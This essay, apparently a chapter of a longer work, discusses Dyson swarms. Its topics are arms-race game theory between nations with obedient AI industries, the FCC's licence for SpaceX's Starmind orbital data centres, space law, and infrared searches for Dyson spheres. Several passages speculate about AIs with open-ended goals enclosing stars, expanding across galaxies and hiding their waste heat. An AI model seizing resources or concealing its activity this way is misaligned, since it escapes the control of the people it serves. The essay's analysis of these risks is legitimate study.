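Rivals could surround the Sun with collectors even if every AI involved did exactly what its owners asked. Suppose two countries each own a self-replicating industry run by an obedient AI. Both would rather not build a Dyson sphere, but each fears what the other could do with even a partial swarm. A swarm that intercepted a millionth of the Sun's light would give its owner millions of times the power humanity uses now.

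### Why rivals might build what neither wants

The table scores the possible outcomes for countries A and B, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A builds** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

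The result depends on how much a country gains by building alone. When building alone scores 4, a country will build even if it is certain that its rival won't, unless someone can punish it. If building alone scored 2 instead, each country would do best by holding back as long as it expected the other to hold back too. Good telescopes and a little trust might then be enough to prevent the race.

The weaker country may have more reason to start building a swarm. Waste heat limits how much industry Earth can hold. A country that was losing the race on the ground could move into space early, where that limit doesn't apply, and overtake a richer rival that stayed on Earth. The rival would expect this and might go first or try to sabotage the project.

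The economist Robin Hanson described a harsher kind of competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a paper about settling other stars. In his model, colonists reach a star, use its resources to grow and then send out "seeds" to settle more stars. Colonists differ in how long they stay, how many seeds they launch and how fast those seeds fly. After many rounds, the colonists at the frontier all descend from those who got there first, so they behave in whatever way lets colonists spread fastest. If stripping each star system and moving on is fastest, the frontier will consist of colonists who do that, even if most of the original settlers would have strongly objected.

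The same selection could happen around one star. Suppose two builders start with equal swarms. One doubles its swarm every year, while the other uses a little of its power for other things and takes 1.1 years to double. After 43 years, the faster builder has 15 times as many collectors as the slower one. This can happen without anyone choosing it and without the faster builder being hostile.

Hanson's argument is weaker within the solar system, however, because it depends on colonists being too far apart to police one another. A message between neighbouring stars takes years, but one sent across a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun takes less than seven minutes. The race would also end once collectors surrounded the Sun.

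Sunlight also differs from an ordinary shared resource because, in a small swarm, nearly every new collector catches light that nobody was using. The builders therefore compete mostly for material and for power over one another, and start to take each other's light only as the swarm fills up. If existing collectors catch 63 percent of the light and a newcomer builds inside their orbits, 63 percent of the light it catches would otherwise have reached those collectors. Their owners would then have a reason to move inwards themselves, where collisions are more frequent and more violent.

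Competition may have less influence over how the energy is used. Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, that colonists who care about others can expand as fast as anyone else and spend their resources on good ends later. A kind builder could follow the same plan as a ruthless one until the race was over. This is reassuring about the long-term future, but it also gives the kind builder a reason to build a swarm. The argument assumes that ruthless builders have no special advantages, but they may have one, because a party willing to risk wrecking everything can make threats that a cautious party can't.

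### What would stop the race

A single dominant actor would have no rival to outgrow. Nick Bostrom calls such an actor a singleton, meaning one decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could still want the Sun's output for other reasons, and with no outside check, the outcome would depend on who was in charge.

The alternative is an agreement. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the standard account of why shared resources need one. In his example, ranchers graze animals on a common pasture. Each rancher gets the whole benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so together they ruin the grass. According to Alternatives Journal, Hardin thought the only solutions were private ownership and government control, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities manage shared resources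 well through trust, cooperation and reciprocity.

Ostrom's findings show that the tragedy of the commons isn't inevitable, but the communities she studied had advantages that swarm builders might lack. Villagers who share a pasture deal with each other every year, so a cheat can expect to suffer for it the next season. A builder that could gain an unbeatable lead within a few years might never suffer for cheating.

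An agreement therefore has to work faster than the swarm grows. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury. In that time, a swarm that doubled every eight months would grow about 860-fold. Future inspectors would have faster ships, but inspecting seed factories before they left Earth would still be much safer than chasing a swarm afterwards. The countries would also need a way to check what each other's AIs were planning, and an agreed response that no single member could block.

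A swarm covering 1 percent of the sky would give each of ten billion people more than six times the power that all of humanity uses today. If the parties mainly want comfort, they should find it easy to agree to stop at 1 percent. If they want to be stronger than each other, no amount will be enough, and the agreement will have to rely on enforcement.

### A million computers in orbit

Companies have already begun competing to run AI on sunlight collected in space. On 30 January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites carrying computers. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that controls its star's whole output.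 In the same sentence, which Fortune (2026) quotes more fully, SpaceX also promised AI applications for billions of people today.

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which answers the company's opponents, makes a more practical case for the system as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing, using plentiful sunlight and radiators that release heat into space.

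The FCC approved most of the plan on 25 November 2026, but the approval is narrower than the headlines suggest. The conditions include:

- **Deadlines.** SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033. According to Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, it must then deploy 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX misses these milestones, it loses the authorisation, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports.
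- **Altitude.** SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, and the FCC allowed six bands that reach no higher than 1,002 kilometres. It accepted the company's plan for preventing debris only below 600 kilometres, so SpaceX has to file another application before it launches anything higher.
- **Radio.** The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. The licence covers backup radio links for emergencies, and SpaceX must stop transmitting if it receives evidence that these interfere with other systems, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026).
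- **Disposal.** SpaceX wanted permission to move dead satellites from the higher orbits into storage orbits around Earth or the Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC postponed that decision because SpaceX had not given it enough information.

SpaceX had also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines and the bond that a company forfeits if it fails to deploy. The FCC imposed the deadlines above but required no bond.

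The finished network, called Starmind, would fall far short of a Dyson sphere. Ya Libnan's *SpaceX wants to power AI with sunlight from orbit* (2026) cites SpaceX's specifications for an average computing load of 175 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites would therefore use 1.75 × 10^11 watts. That is about 1.6 times the average power that the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030, but less than 1 percent of humanity's energy use and about 5 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output.

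| Stage | Usable power | Doublings after a million satellites |
|---|---|---|
| A million Starmind satellites | 1.75 × 10^11 W | 0 |
| All of humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 W | 7 |
| All the light passing within 1,002 km of Earth | 1.5 × 10^16 W | 16 |
| Swarm covering one-millionth of the sky | 1.3 × 10^20 W | 29 |
| Swarm covering 1 percent of the sky | 1.3 × 10^24 W | 43 |

The third row assumes that satellites could catch all the sunlight that just misses Earth and turn a quarter of it into electricity. Real satellites could never fly that close together, so growth around Earth would have to stop well before the sixteenth doubling. To go further, the builder would need to spread collectors around the Sun and eventually make them from material mined in space. Starmind is only a small first step towards a Dyson swarm, because its satellites come from factories on Earth and the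 licence doesn't require SpaceX to develop machines that copy themselves.

### Can orbital data centres compete with the ground?

Competition will push computing into space only if space offers something that customers or governments will pay for. Space offers more sunlight, but sunlight isn't the main expense of a data centre. A panel in permanent sunlight receives about five times as much energy as one at a good desert site, where night and weather reduce the average to perhaps 250 watts per square metre.

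Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity costs about $5,300. Free power in orbit would save only about 15 percent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity, and the owner would still have to launch the chip.

Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* (the headline wrongly names OneWeb, a different satellite operator) says launch prices would have to fall to $200 per kilogram for orbital data centres to become viable. At that price, the electricity saved would pay for launching a 175-kilowatt satellite only if the satellite weighed less than about three tonnes. This comparison leaves out the cost of the spacecraft and of the building and grid connection a ground data centre needs.

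The number of launches is a more immediate obstacle. In *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026), the satellite industry analyst Glenn Canales predicts a pilot fleet at most. He notes that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, the large rocket on which the plan depends, and that Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application, but the arithmetic supports his prediction. SpaceX would have to launch an average of 180,000 satellites a year between the 2035 and 2040 deadlines. With 145 launches a year, each rocket would have to carry about 1,240 satellites. If Starship lifts 100 tonnes, each satellite could weigh only about 80 kilograms.

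These satellites will be much too large for that. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a craft at least 70 metres across, with a radiator array of 110 square metres and solar panels that supply up to 250 kilowatts. SpaceX would therefore need many times more launches, and would have to keep launching to replace satellites that wore out. If each lasted five years, maintaining a fleet of a million would take 200,000 new satellites a year.

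Cooling looks difficult but possible. Like any collector in space, a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. If the 110 square metres of panel radiate perfectly from both faces, they have to run at about 70 °C to shed 175 kilowatts, and at just over 100 °C to shed 250. Those figures ignore heat arriving from Earth. Chips can work at 70 °C, though with little margin, and a failed chip would be hard to replace. In an April 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office named heat and collisions as significant challenges for orbital data centres.

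Collisions endanger everyone who uses nearby orbits. About 17,000 satellites are operating now, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, so a full network would multiply the total by about 60. SpaceX has promised to test each satellite in a low orbit before raising it, and the FCC wants reports every six months on close approaches.

These objections make a million satellites by 2040 very unlikely with foreseeable launch capacity. They apply much less to a period in which AI can design rockets and run factories. Companies might also choose orbital computing for reasons other than price. If they have to wait years for a grid connection or planning permit on the ground, a more expensive computer in orbit may be worth buying because it starts working sooner.

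### Does the race already exist?

Some of the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma are already visible on a tiny scale. Marcia Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX staked its future growth on AI when it sold shares to the public in June.

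Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded, asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application, while his rocket company Blue Origin has applied to launch orbital data centres of its own. These positions are consistent, since a company can want its rival to stop and still prepare in case it doesn't.

The FCC's deadlines add to the pressure. They are meant to stop companies from reserving scarce frequencies without using them, but a licence holder that expands too slowly loses permission to expand further. Governments may also compete for builders by making their rules more attractive. In July 2026, when the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules, a statement accompanying the decision said that the United States should be "the best place to launch, operate, and license".

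All this is still ordinary commercial competition, in which a company loses money if it builds more computing capacity than customers will buy. The race becomes dangerous in the way Hanson describes only if extra power strengthens the builder enough that it wants still more, regardless of customer demand. An industry of machines that build each other would meet that condition more easily than a satellite company that has to pay wages and launch bills.

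The approval also shows that a regulator may have to consider little of the larger question. The FCC judged the application mostly on radio signals and debris, although the application openly described the project as a step towards harnessing the Sun's full power. The agency decided that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind* explains that the FCC declined to assess emissions from the launches, citing a policy adopted in October under which activities in space fall outside the main US environmental law. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed".

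### Who may take the Sun's energy?

The main international law here is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space, and requires that this use benefit all countries. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way.

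A small swarm looks legal under these articles. Satellites have run on sunlight for decades without anyone regarding it as theft, and Article I protects the freedom to use space. A complete swarm is much more doubtful, because it would take nearly all the Sun's light and fill the best orbits, leaving other countries unable to exercise that freedom. That looks very much like appropriation by use, but the treaty doesn't mention sunlight or specify how much of the Sun a swarm could cover before use becomes appropriation.

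Article II mentions only nations, but a company wouldn't be exempt, because Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Article IX requires states to pay due regard to one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, which would surely include darkening another country's fields. But the treaty creates no court or police force, and any member can leave on a year's notice. A swarm that doubled every eight months would less than triple in that year, so the notice period could be useful, but only if other countries were ready to act.

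The law on orbits is more developed, because countries have already quarrelled over them. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, where a satellite stays over one point on the ground. Other countries rejected the claim. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates satellite frequencies and the orbits that go with them, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. In 1988, however, its members set a modest precedent for reserving shares for latecomers when they agreed to set aside at least one geostationary position for every country.

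Building a swarm from Mercury's material also raises the question of who may mine the planet. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own resources they extract in space, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that many countries have signed since 2020, say that extraction isn't in itself national appropriation. These rules make sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but they are strange when applied to a whole planet, because a miner could remove all of it and still say it had never claimed the territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which no major space power has joined, instead declares the Moon and the solar system's other celestial bodies, apart from Earth, the common heritage of mankind, and calls for an international system to govern mining once it becomes feasible.

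Some people who work on the long-term future want rules on space resources in place before anyone can break them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), include the seizure of space resources among the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring. The case for acting early is that countries share more readily while none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one country owns a working seed factory, it has much more to lose from sharing.

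An early agreement could ban self-replicating factories beyond Earth until a large majority of countries approved them, or cap each owner's covering fraction. It could also give each country a share of the Sun's output in advance. Shares would give poorer countries something to sell or lease, but might encourage the race by turning sunlight into property. A ban would avoid that problem but reward anyone who cheated, so it would depend heavily on inspection.

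### The case for building one on purpose

Many people think a swarm could do enormous good in the right hands. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known argument. He writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". If that energy could support worthwhile lives, delaying its use means losing some of them. Assuming ten billion people could live around an average star, he estimates that each second's delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10^14 potential lives. The figure would be far higher if computers could run human minds.

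Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than building quickly. Stars and galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1 percent of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this reasoning, a race that finished a swarm within decades would be far worse than a slower project if it made extinction even slightly more likely.

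The argument depends on counting it as a loss when people who could have lived never exist. Many people reject that and think we owe nothing to those who will never exist. Bostrom allows for this view and notes that it makes speed more important, because people alive today will die while they wait. They would still need to survive the construction to benefit from it.

People disagree sharply about whether a free and democratic humanity would ever choose to capture the Sun's output. Sceptics are usually objecting to a more extreme project, dismantling the Sun itself. They argue that most people will want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and raising children there, that some communities will always want this, and that no majority would vote to replace the real Sun with an imitation. On this view, if anyone takes the Sun apart, it will probably be a dictatorship. People who wanted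 more energy could go to other stars instead, or remove so little of the Sun that nobody on Earth noticed.

Supporters reply that majorities have often opposed new technologies they later came to value, and that artificial light could make Earth's sky look the same as it does now. They also argue that inaction is not harmless, because the Sun keeps burning hydrogen that later generations might want.

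The sceptics are more convincing about the Sun than about a swarm. A swarm can leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, so people would see the same Sun rise each morning. Its builders can also stop at 1 percent of the Sun's output, and its owners can dismantle it if later generations object. The reply about new technologies isn't very strong either way, since it shows only that majorities sometimes change their minds, and waiting would give them time for that.

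Waiting also seems to sacrifice little. If each year of delay loses about a billionth of the resources humanity could ever reach, as Greenblatt's estimate for a patient AI suggests, a thousand years of argument would lose about a millionth. A civilisation with no rivals could easily accept that loss, but one racing a competitor couldn't, so even people who want a swarm have reason to settle who controls it before anyone begins.

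## Does the absence of visible Dyson spheres count against the prediction?

Astronomers have searched for Dyson spheres around other stars for about forty years without confirming one. Anyone who expects AIs with open-ended goals to surround their stars with collectors has to explain this. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and most of those that might have planets with complex life are older than the Sun, so other civilisations could have built such AIs long before humans existed.

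The objection is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when the universe is so large and old. Suppose civilisations arise fairly often, many of them create an AI with an open-ended goal, and such an AI usually encloses its star and spreads to other stars. Some galaxies should then glow in the infrared with waste heat. If none do, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, possibly the one about what the AI does.

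The idea that AI destroys the civilisations that build it doesn't explain why we see no Dyson spheres. The AI would still be there afterwards, and if it had an open-ended goal, its own swarms of collectors should be visible.

### How cheaply a civilisation could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-replicating machine. They chose this mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree. Launchers powered by a complete Dyson sphere would fire the probes, so each probe would need fuel only to slow down on arrival.

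| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time a full sphere needs to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Even the most energy-intensive of these options uses no more energy than the Sun emits in six hours. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion option would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

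The same calculation, run backwards, gives the number of galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, the number is 388 million. So we have to explain why no probes have arrived from those galaxies, as well as from our own.

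Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If large dust grains were ten times as common between galaxies as they assumed, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our small group of galaxies.

However, easy travel doesn't by itself imply a visible glow. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation could enclose one star in the Milky Way, use its energy to send probes to all the others, and probably escape notice. A galaxy would glow only if the colonists went on to use much of its starlight, as AIs with open-ended goals presumably would.

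### How to look for waste heat

A swarm's waste heat is much easier to detect than the dimming it causes, because ordinary stars emit little infrared. If a swarm at 300 K covered 1 percent of a Sun-like star, the star's visible light would dim by 1 percent, which astronomers could easily miss. But at a wavelength of 12 microns, the star would look about seven times brighter than it would without the swarm.

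Most searches use data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths up to 22 microns. Astronomers compare its measurements with visible-light data and look for objects that emit more infrared than expected.

Dust causes most of the false alarms because, like a Dyson sphere, it absorbs starlight and gives off heat. Young stars, colliding planets and old red giants can all have plenty of it. In his review, Wright describes an earlier search of IRAS satellite data that found four good candidates, all probably distant red giants. Dyson had expected this problem. In 1966 he wrote that nobody should call an object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent kinds of observation.

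### Seven candidates and the galaxies behind them

The largest search of individual stars is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) looked for swarms that capture at least about 10 percent of a star's light, at temperatures of 100 to 1,000 K and distances of up to about 16,000 light years. In the most favourable case, they showed that at most about 1 star in 100,000 has such a swarm. The limit was much weaker for many combinations of distance, temperature and covering fraction.

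The team's next paper, *Project Hephaistos* (2024), examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven candidates, all small, cool stars called red dwarfs. Their excess infrared made up 7 to 17 percent of their total light and matched what a swarm at 100 to 300 K would emit. Young stars can have enough dust to produce this much infrared, but none of the seven showed the usual signs of youth.

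Astronomers then found radio sources near three of the seven candidates in the sky. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that we can detect, but galaxies with active black holes often do. A very dusty galaxy behind each of these stars could explain both the radio waves and the infrared. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) looked for further signs of such galaxies and found that most of the candidates seem to shift position slightly between visible and infrared images. That would happen if the two kinds of light came from different objects.

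Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two candidates with no known radio source, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE had recorded each star and its neighboring galaxy as a single object because it blurs together anything closer than about 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths. A swarm would have appeared less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, and neither star showed any excess infrared of its own.

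The 2024 team thought background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that a given star had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of lying in front of a suitable galaxy, which gives two or three coincidences among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. But some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applied to all five million stars, the same odds give about 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have removed many of these cases. They say similar galaxies could explain all seven candidates, but nobody has yet counted galaxies that faint.

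### Searches of whole galaxies

A single swarm in another galaxy is too faint to see, so astronomers search other galaxies for civilisations that have enclosed a large share of the stars. Griffith and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects in the WISE data for unusually red colours. They found no clear case, but many natural galaxies are also very red. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, estimate that this method could rule out only swarms that capture more than 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight.

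Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set much lower limits for 19,617 galaxies. They calculated how much waste heat each galaxy could contain if technology produced all its infrared at 12 or 22 microns. For swarms at 150 to 600 K, the typical limit was 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. A typical galaxy could still hold complete Dyson spheres around half a billion Sun-like stars without exceeding that limit.

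The sample size also limits how common such galaxies can be. If a fraction f of galaxies contained detectable swarms, the chance of finding none among N would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5 percent when f = 3/N. Huang and colleagues conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 in 6,200 nearby galaxies has swarms at about 300 K that use at least 21 percent of a Milky Way's starlight.

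Curtis and colleagues object that these are only upper limits and that the method could never identify a real swarm. The method also assumes the same amount of starlight for every galaxy and excludes galaxies whose colours suggest a dusty black hole or rapid star formation, although a galaxy full of swarms might look much the same. Huang and colleagues had tested the effect of this exclusion and found that keeping those galaxies hardly changed their limit on how common swarms are.

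Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 galaxies, using measurements from the ultraviolet to the infrared. To test the method, they added artificial swarm signals to the data and tried to recover them. In elliptical galaxies, which contain little dust, they detected about half the signals when the swarms captured 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. In star-forming spiral galaxies, the swarms had to capture about 20 percent for the same detection rate. In the unaltered data, none of the 129 galaxies showed evidence of a swarm.

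| Search | What it examined | Share of starlight a swarm must capture to be detectable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects | 50 to 80 percent | No clear case |
| *Project Hephaistos I* | Milky Way stars up to 16,000 light years away | At least about 10 percent | At best, no more than 1 star in 100,000 |
| *Project Hephaistos* (2024) | Five million stars within 1,000 light years | Candidates had 7 to 17 percent | Seven candidates, of which Webb has ruled out two |
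| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | Typical upper limit of 1.7 to 2.9 percent | At 21 percent or more, no more than 1 galaxy in 6,200 |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | 4 to 5 percent in quiet galaxies, about 20 percent in spirals | None |

These searches also show galaxies as they were when their light left them. Light from a typical galaxy in Huang's sample took about 270 million years to reach us, so if a civilisation has enclosed every star there since that light left, we could not yet see the change.

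### What an empty sky can't tell apart

The searches make it much less likely that two claims are both true: that AIs with open-ended goals build visible swarms, and that such AIs have arisen near us. They can't show which claim is wrong.

Suppose someone gives each claim an even chance of being true and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that if both are true, the surveys had a 90 percent chance of finding a swarm. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of the surveys finding no swarm in that case, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

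| Do such AIs build visible swarms? | Has one arisen near enough to see? | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 100% | 32% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 100% | 32% |
| No | No | 25% | 100% | 32% |

The probability that such AIs build visible swarms falls from 50 to 35 percent after a search finds none, and so does the probability that such an AI has arisen near enough to see. The two explanations, that these AIs don't build visible swarms and that none has arisen near enough, remain equally likely.

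The absence of visible Dyson spheres counts more strongly against the prediction if someone already thought alien AIs were common. Suppose they were 50 percent confident that such AIs build visible swarms. If they gave only a 1 percent chance that one had arisen near enough to detect, seeing no swarms lowers that confidence to 49.8 percent. If they gave it a 99 percent chance, their confidence drops to about 10 percent.

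The absence of visible Dyson spheres would therefore be a strong argument against the prediction if we had good reason to believe that many alien AIs exist. If a thousand AIs with open-ended goals had arisen within range, and surveys would have spotted any swarms they built, finding none would mean that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such AIs build them. But nobody has detected another civilisation, and estimates of how often life begins and becomes intelligent differ by many orders of magnitude.

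Armstrong and Sandberg's result makes the puzzle harder by adding millions of galaxies from which a civilisation could have reached us. It also makes lack of interest a less convincing explanation, because every faction of every civilisation would have to share it. Any faction that wanted to expand could eventually gather the resources to do so, and even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might occupy them to keep rivals out.

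### Why observers might see an empty sky anyway

Even if expanding civilisations are fairly common, observers like us may be likely to see none. If expansion stops new civilisations from arising wherever it reaches, we could exist only in a place it hasn't reached yet. There would then be no swarms near us, however common they were elsewhere.

Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) built a model around this idea. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the places it occupies and prevents others from arising there. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

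The selection effect doesn't explain why we see no distant expansion that is still on its way. Whether we would see one depends on its speed. Suppose a civilisation starts to expand a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years. If its probes travel at half the speed of light, they arrive a billion years after the light, and observers here could see them coming throughout that time. At 90 percent of light speed, that falls to about 110 million years, and at 99 percent to about 10 million. Most observers would then live before the light arrived and see nothing.

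Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. This is consistent, but the empty sky can't also test their model, because they used it to choose the speed.

The selection effect is also weaker if expanding AIs leave inhabited planets their sunlight. New observers could then arise inside an AI's territory, and they would see enclosed stars all around them. If most such AIs would spare planets like Earth, the absence of visible Dyson spheres is therefore stronger evidence against nearby expansion.

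### Swarms that the surveys would miss

A swarm can escape an infrared search if it is cold enough. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only above 100 K, because colder swarms give off most of their heat at wavelengths the data don't cover. Cold swarms need far more material to capture the same light, so a builder in a hurry would probably avoid them. Curtis and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lacki, which searched about three million galaxies and found none that was fully enclosed and radiating just above the temperature of the cosmic background.

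The builder could also store the energy or beam it away from us. *SETI with Gaia* (2018) proposes a search that doesn't depend on waste heat. It compares a star's distance, measured from its apparent movement as Earth orbits the Sun, with the distance its brightness suggests. A star whose swarm blocks 90 percent of its light would seem about three times as far away as it is. If the swarm blocks 10 percent, the star would seem only about 5 percent farther away, so the method works best for nearly complete spheres.

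Some AIs might prefer black holes to stars. In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical machine intelligences that run on energy from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the disc of gas around such a black hole can emit 10^37 to 10^40 watts, at least tens of billions of times the Sun's output. A mind that wanted to hide could send its waste heat out along the jets of matter that many such black holes produce, though it would lose some efficiency.

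Natural dust around a black hole can closely resemble a swarm. When Curtis, Rowland and colleagues modelled the galaxy M77, their method could attribute the infrared from its dusty centre to either dust or a swarm. Swarms around black holes would therefore be hardest to detect where the most power is available.

This possibility gives little reason to think an AI would ignore the Sun. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about 26,000 light years away and currently gives off only as much power as a few hundred Suns. An AI would still need energy to travel there.

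Swarms might also be common but short-lived. Lacki calculated that collisions could destroy a full swarm within days if its members were not steered. This could explain why we see no abandoned swarms, but an AI still using its swarm would presumably maintain it.

Swarms that no longer exist may have left dust. In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) propose searching lunar soil for tiny artificial grains that drifted in from other stars over billions of years, which nobody has done yet. They calculate that finding none in a cubic metre would rule out a galaxy in which a typical Sun-like star had released more than about a tenth of Earth's mass in long-lasting artificial dust. That is nearly twice the mass of Mercury and about 1,800 times the mass of a full thin-film sphere, so every Sun-like star could once have had a light swarm and the search could still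 find nothing.

The absence of visible Dyson spheres counts most against the prediction if its explanation would also apply to our own AI. Capable AIs may usually have goals that limited resources can satisfy, or find that a swarm isn't worth its risks. Some may be waiting for the universe to cool, though even they would have reason to stop their stars wasting fuel. Or it may be impossible for any species to build machines that fully copy themselves from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg see no theoretical reason for such a limit, but it would explain why we see no Dyson spheres, and it would also keep an AI from capturing the Sun's output.
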